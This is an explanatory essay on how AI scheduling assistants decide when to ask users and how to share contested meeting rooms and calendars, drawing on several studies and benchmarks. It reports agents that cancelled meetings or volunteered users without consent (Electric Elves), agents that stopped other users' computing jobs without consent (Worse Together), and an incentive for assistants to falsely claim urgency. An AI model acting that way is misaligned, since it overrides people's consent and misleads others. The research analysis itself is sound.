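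An agent with plenty of other work can gain by asking earlier, because the user may answer before that work is finished. An assistant planning a trip could ask on Monday whether Thursday's one-to-one can move, and compare flights while it waits. The order of questions also matters. Wang and colleagues proved that no ranking that scores each task separately is always best. Their method accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other, and in 864 simulated cases it reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model includes a penalty for delay but doesn't account for offers that disappear, so a calendar assistant should probably ask about expiring invitations earlier than the method would suggest.

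### When no reply comes

Whenever an assistant asks a question, it needs a plan for what to do if the user doesn't reply. Suppose the assistant that is 70% sure will act on its best guess if no reply comes in time. If the chance of a timely reply is r, the expected loss from asking is 2 + (1 − r) × 3, which is less than the expected loss of 3 from acting at once only if r is above two-thirds. For a user who answers 60% of messages in time, the expected loss from asking is 3.2, so asking isn't worthwhile.

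Asking can become better than acting at once if the assistant can delay the decision with little loss. Suppose that postponing it after the first deadline adds a loss of 0.5 and gives the same question another 60% chance of a reply. If the user hasn't replied by the first deadline, the expected loss is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 instead of 3. The total expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 2.68, which is lower than the loss from acting at once.

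In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California put a system called Electric Elves in charge of its own meetings. Each person had a software agent that could tell colleagues the person was running late, delay or cancel a meeting, and volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports that agents in the first version learned from examples when to ask their users, then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

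The group then added a time limit, so that if the user didn't answer within five minutes, the agent decided alone. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Other mistakes had less to do with users not answering. One agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

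The time limit failed because it returned the decision to the agent, which had asked the user because it lacked the information to decide well. Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with planned sequences of steps. An agent might ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if there was still no answer, and decide alone only later. It chose a sequence by weighing the likely quality of its own decision against the user's, the chance that the user would reply by a given time, and the disruption that waiting and delaying the meeting would each cause the other attendees. A very large penalty effectively ruled out a fourth delay.

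Users could also set limits that the agents had to obey, such as not moving meetings to lunchtime or asking in situations where the user knew they would respond. The new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues judged the decisions consistently sensible, but they had built the system and were among its roughly ten users.

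*AutoSwarm* (2026), a more recent system for coordinating many agents, keeps a question open after its time limit and doesn't treat the missing answer as approval. The agent can continue, but its later steps include a record of what it still doesn't know, and a supervising agent can seek clarification or reassign the work.

A calendar assistant could state its default in the question itself. If a talk conflicts with a one-to-one on Thursday, the assistant might write on Monday that it has accepted the talk, can cancel until Wednesday at 18:00, and will move the one-to-one to next week unless the user objects. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant follows the plan but doesn't record it as the user's preference. If accepting the talk would be final, the assistant should first check whether it can place a hold, and a second message on Wednesday morning may be worth the interruption.

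## What changes when several people want the same resource?

The calculations so far include only one person's losses. When the assistant skips the one-to-one so that the user can hear the specialist, the user loses 0.6, but the colleague loses something too. If the colleague needed the user's advice before a decision on Friday, the colleague's loss may be much larger than the user's gain from the talk.

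The assistant can't just add the colleague's loss to the sum, because the 6 and the 4 are on this user's own scale. A colleague who rates the meeting a 9 may care about it more, or may just rate everything highly. The assistant also has no access to the colleague's calendar, so it can't tell what else would have to move. If everyone has their own assistant, each one has access to only one calendar and has to request information about the others.

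### Five assistants and five meetings

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models cope with this. Five agents each manage a private calendar of 16 slots, mostly full of errands, some of which can't move. Five meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the agents. The agents exchange messages, and then each participant separately enters the meeting in its own calendar. The meeting counts as scheduled only if all three pick the same slot and any earlier meetings they moved still match across calendars.

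Moving an errand or an earlier meeting carries a penalty. In 45 of the 90 tasks, the penalty is 1 for everything. In the other 45, the penalty for moving an errand is 1, 2 or 3, but the agents see these values as 1, 10 and 100 because models in pilot runs treated the smaller differences as unimportant. For comparison, an exact solver with access to every calendar finds the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

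Each cell in the table below gives the result with equal costs, then with varied costs. Excess cost is how much more an agent's own user bore than their share under the solver's schedule. Uneven burden is how far that excess is from the group's average. The last column estimates how many slots' worth of information the other agents learned about the user's calendar, beyond a fixed allowance.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Uneven burden | Information revealed |
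|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% / 84% | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 13.7 / 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% / 82% | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 8.9 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% / 79% | 0.25 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.72 | 8.9 / 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83% / 77% | 0.40 / 1.49 | 0.54 / 1.38 | 5.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% / 77% | 0.44 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93% / 79% | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.66 | 10.5 / 8.6 |
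| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% / 84% | 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.96 | 19.2 / 15.3 |

Some increase in excess cost is expected in the varied tasks, because moving an errand costs 2 on average instead of 1. The excess roughly doubled or rose by less for most models, and it fell for two. GPT-5.4 Mini's excess nearly quadrupled, although it scheduled about as many meetings as Llama 4 Maverick, which had the lowest excess. The measure leaves out failed meetings, so a model can also have a low excess because it didn't schedule the difficult ones.

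Sending more messages didn't reliably help. Even among agents that scheduled all their meetings, about a quarter left their user with a worse result than the solver did.

### What a discreet assistant leaves out

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its user's calendar. Zou and colleagues searched the messages and found that it mentioned inconvenience or constraints on its own side in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It proposed slots and reported availability at least as often as they did, so the other agents knew when its user could meet, but seldom how much trouble that would cause.

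Suppose three assistants can schedule a meeting at 10:00 or 15:00. Ana would have to move another commitment to meet at 10:00, which would be 3 units of inconvenience. Ben would have to move one to meet at 15:00, which would be 1 unit. If Ana's assistant reports only that 10:00 is possible, the group may well choose it. Ana then bears 3 units of inconvenience when Ben could have borne 1, and nobody else can tell, because the other calendars show only a meeting at 10:00.

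The benchmark's instructions told agents not to share their cost functions but allowed general statements about difficulty. Saying "I can do 10:00, but it's hard for me" would have been enough, without the reason. Secrecy alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4 Mini's result, because Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less in total and had the most evenly distributed burden in the varied tasks.

In a simple program that did well, each participant sends the organiser its cost for every slot, without reasons, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total. The program scheduled every meeting, with an excess cost of 0.26 in the equal tasks and 0.32 in the varied ones. However, it reveals everyone's availability, and it works because the researchers put all the costs on one scale. It also depends on honest reports, which the benchmark assumes throughout.

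### Moving the meeting that moves more easily

Researchers considered recoverability in meeting scheduling long before language models were used for it. *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem* (Modi and Veloso, 2005) studies what an agent should do when a new meeting needs an hour that is already booked for another. Its rule keeps whichever meeting would be harder to reschedule and moves the other.

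They estimate this from how full the participants' calendars are. If two people's calendars are 90% and 40% full, the chance that both are free in a given slot is about 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. For two people whose calendars are 30% full, it is 49%. (The printed inequality seems to run the wrong way, because their "difficulty" score is really this chance of a free slot, but their explanation makes the intended direction clear.)

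With ten possible slots left in the week, the busy pair has about a 46% chance of finding another time, and the other pair will almost certainly find one. The chance of finding another time is part of the recoverable share ρ, so the rule protects meetings with a low ρ.

Modi and Veloso simulated an organisation of 32 people at four ranks, with the highest rank's calendars 90% full and the lowest's 30%. They added a four-person meeting and counted how often the agents failed to find a time for it and for everything it displaced.

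| When a new meeting conflicts with an old one | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Always move the old one | most |
| Never move the old one | about half |
| Move it if it has fewer participants | 28% |
| Move it if it is easier to reschedule | 2% |

Always moving meetings led to chains of further moves, and 384 of the 500 runs hit the time limit. The rule based on difficulty avoided this with about as many messages as the rule that counts participants.

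The rule ignores value, though. A trivial meeting between two executives would displace an important one between two junior employees because the executives are busier. If higher-ranked people have fuller calendars, as in the simulation, the same junior employees will have to move their meetings repeatedly. An assistant also needs the value v, as in the v(1 − ρ) rule, but it can't compare v across people.

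CalBench includes a version of this rule that treats all agents as equally hard to schedule, and therefore moves a meeting only if the new one has more participants. Every meeting in the benchmark has three participants, so this version never moves one. It scheduled only 62–63% of meetings, but that isn't evidence against the rule itself.

### If unique requests win, every request is unique

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same meeting room every Thursday. Ana's request can wait in three weeks out of four, but not in the fourth. If she doesn't get the room, she loses 1 point in a week when she can wait and 5 in a week when she can't. The same is true of Ben on his own scale, and nobody can predict which weeks will be urgent. The room goes to whoever says their request can't wait. If both or neither say so, a coin toss decides.

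These are the average weekly losses if each of them either reports honestly or always claims urgency:

| | Ben is honest | Ben always claims urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | Ana 0.63, Ben 0.63 | Ana 1.38, Ben 0.25 |
| Ana always claims urgency | Ana 0.25, Ben 1.38 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Ana loses less by exaggerating whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If both exaggerate, their claims carry no information and a coin toss decides who gets the room, which is worse for both than if both had been honest. An assistant that maximises its own user's expected value would also exaggerate, even if nobody told it to lie.

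Checking claims is the most direct remedy. An assistant can often confirm from an organiser's programme or an event's recurrence rule that there is no second session. It doesn't have to check every time. A false claim in a routine week gains Ana 0.5 on average if Ben is honest, so if the assistant checks one claim in five, any penalty above 2.5 makes lying unprofitable. Automatically losing the next two conflicts is a penalty of about 2.75, which would be enough. But confirming that an event happens once doesn't show how much Ana could make up later. A check may also require her to disclose why she needs the room, which she may reasonably want to keep private.

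### Rationing priority

With a budget of priority claims, nobody has to inspect anyone else's reasons. If Ana can claim priority once every four weeks and uses her claim on a routine request, she won't have it if something urgent comes up in that time. She therefore only has to weigh her current need against her own later needs, not against Ben's.

A fixed allowance is crude, however. If Ana has a one-in-four chance of an urgent request each week, she will have two or more in 26% of four-week periods and none in 32%. In a period with none, she may as well use her claim on something routine in the last week.

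*Karma* schemes are more flexible. People bid credits for a resource, the highest bidder gets it and pays, and the system shares the payment among everyone. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested this with 400 people recruited online in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*. Random pairs within groups of 20 bid over 50 rounds for a resource that was worth 1 to a person in an ordinary round and 5 or 9 in an urgent one, depending on the version. Each person started with nine credits that they couldn't trade for money.

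About 90% of the participants did better than they would have with random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped taking part. People tended to bid too much in ordinary rounds, but the system was still beneficial despite fairly large mistakes. According to Elokda and colleagues, American food banks already use a similar system to share out donations.

Karma gives everyone roughly equal claims, which isn't always fair. A nurse whose shifts change without notice may have many more urgent conflicts than a colleague with fixed hours, and would run out of credits sooner. The experiment didn't cover this situation, because everyone in it had the same chance of an urgent round.

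Payments can also make people more honest about how inconvenient a time is. *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2021) describes a scheme in which an organiser offers several times, the others score them, and rewards in an artificial currency give them a reason to score truthfully. In CalBench's version, participants pay more points to call a time inconvenient than to call it easy. This version scheduled at least 99% of meetings when offers were broad, but fewer than half when each offer was limited to two times to protect privacy. All the programs followed the rules, so these results don't show whether the payments would stop an agent from cheating.

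Charging real money would also make claims costly, but it would give more hours to people who have more money. A manager who can easily pay $50 for a room doesn't necessarily need it more than an intern who can't.

### A rotation over four weeks

Ana and Ben will both want the room again next Thursday, so they also have the simpler option of taking turns. Suppose only Ana's request is urgent in the second week and only Ben's in the third.

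| Week | Ana's loss without the room | Ben's loss without the room | Strict turns | Turns with one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Ana | Ana |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Ben | Ana |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Ana | Ben |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Ben | Ben |
| Total loss | | | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Ana and Ben each get the room twice under either schedule, but the swap cuts each person's loss from 6 to 2. They can agree to it without foreseeing Ben's urgent week. In the second week, Ana asks for Ben's turn and offers hers in the third. A future turn is worth 2 on average, so she gives up 2 to avoid losing 5. Ben gives up 1 to gain 2, though he would refuse if his own request were urgent. Ana would lose by pretending to be in a hurry, because in a routine week she would give up 2 to save 1.

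This example is convenient because the two urgent weeks fall on opposite sides of the rotation, but the method may work well in general. *Taking turns* (Leo, 2017) studied two people who share a regular chore and sometimes swap, and found flexible turn-taking surprisingly efficient, even compared with schemes that use money. In the room example, strict rotation is fair but no better on average than a coin toss, because it ignores urgency. *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011) found that people tend to take turns when the stakes vary little between occasions, but when the stakes vary widely, they go ahead only if the occasion is worth enough to them.

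A swap relies on a later turn of similar value, so it can't settle a dispute over the specialist's only visit unless the loser can get something else in return. A swap also requires the assistants to record who owes whom a turn.

Language models don't always work out how to take turns by themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an early model, kept choosing its own preferred option every round in an experiment where people typically learn to alternate. Asking it to predict the other player's move first improved coordination. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents played Snowdrift, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In 583 of 600 pairs using a Qwen model, both agents switched every round, but 88% of those pairs switched in step, so both agents kept making the same choice. A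 designer could avoid this by writing the rotation into the shared calendar.

### Getting a good deal for one user

An assistant can also be too accommodating. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), an assistant receives a meeting request from another person's agent. The assistant has its user's preference for each time slot, and the other agent's preferences are exactly opposite. At least three slots are free for both. The assistant scores 1 if it gets its user the best of these slots and 0 if it accepts the worst.

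The models nearly always booked a meeting, but their average score was below the midpoint. Telling them explicitly to work for the user raised scores, with GPT-5.4 gaining the most (0.21). When the other agent tried to manipulate them, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with it and agreed to worse times.

These averages may understate the models' ability. Microsoft Research also reports that Gemini 3 Flash followed a careful process and scored at least 0.5 in 90% of calendar tasks. That is hard to reconcile with an average below the midpoint unless the figures come from different prompts.

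The test also makes every gain for the user a loss for the other person. If both assistants aimed for a score of 1, at least one would have to fail, and they might book nothing. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains models on this calendar task, rewarding the chosen slot only by how well it fits their own user's preferences. Such a reward may reduce excessive politeness, but it gives no credit for honesty or a fair split, so the agent has a reason to call an ordinary request unique. Microsoft Research acknowledges that compromise is sometimes right and that the benchmark leaves out repeated dealings, which make turn-taking possible.

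### One shared agent or many separate ones?

A single agent that serves everybody could see all the requests at once. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used five models and 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome:

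| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The clinic is the closest to an ordinary scheduling conflict. Its calendar is full, so an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine one, who then needs a new appointment. When Opus 5's team missed an urgent patient's deadline, it had often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving somebody. Lack of information was usually not the reason, since at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the missed cases where they arrived over several calls. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other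 callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate to 95%, which was higher than the coordinator's rate without those instructions.

With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the number of agents rose from 4 to 16. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a run can have a high total score even when some users lost work without agreeing to it.

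In the group bookings, the problem was often timing. Agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that made the booking, but that agent had received it before committing in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases but blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A shared calendar could use the same check before any booking an assistant can't reverse.

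The comparison probably favours a coordinator more than real life would. The researchers assigned each job in the computing budget a value on a common scale, and the simulated users described their needs honestly. A coordinator for Ana and Ben would still receive two claims of urgency every Thursday. It would also have to decide how much each person's needs count, a question that separate assistants at least leave open to negotiation.

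### Holding hours that others need

Speculative holds create the same temptation as false claims. Suppose four assistants each need one hour in a meeting room with eight free hours, and each tries to hold three while its user's guests decide. The first two take six hours, the third gets the remaining two and the fourth gets nothing, although eight hours were enough for all four. An assistant shut out this way has good reason to place its holds earlier next time.

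Scheduling methods can produce such holds even when no one intends to hoard. In Modi and Veloso's procedure, a participant who accepts a proposed time reserves it and rejects other meetings for that hour until the organiser confirms a time or gives up. The organiser may go through several proposals, so someone with an open calendar can end up with several hours reserved for one meeting.

In the earlier example, the meeting was worth 10 and the guest had a 60% chance of being able to make each slot. A second hold added 2.4 to the expected value, and a third added about 1. Suppose each hold on a shared room has a 40% chance of turning away somebody who would lose 5. Each hold then causes an expected loss of 2 to other people, so if the two scales are comparable, the assistant should place two holds and not three.

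The assistant can't calculate the loss to others from its own calendar, but the booking system can estimate it from demand and charge the room's bid price in credits for each hold. Charging for the time held, not just for the final booking, would give assistants a reason to release hours while other people can still use them. Without credits, a limit of two simultaneous holds per person would have let all four assistants in the example find a room.
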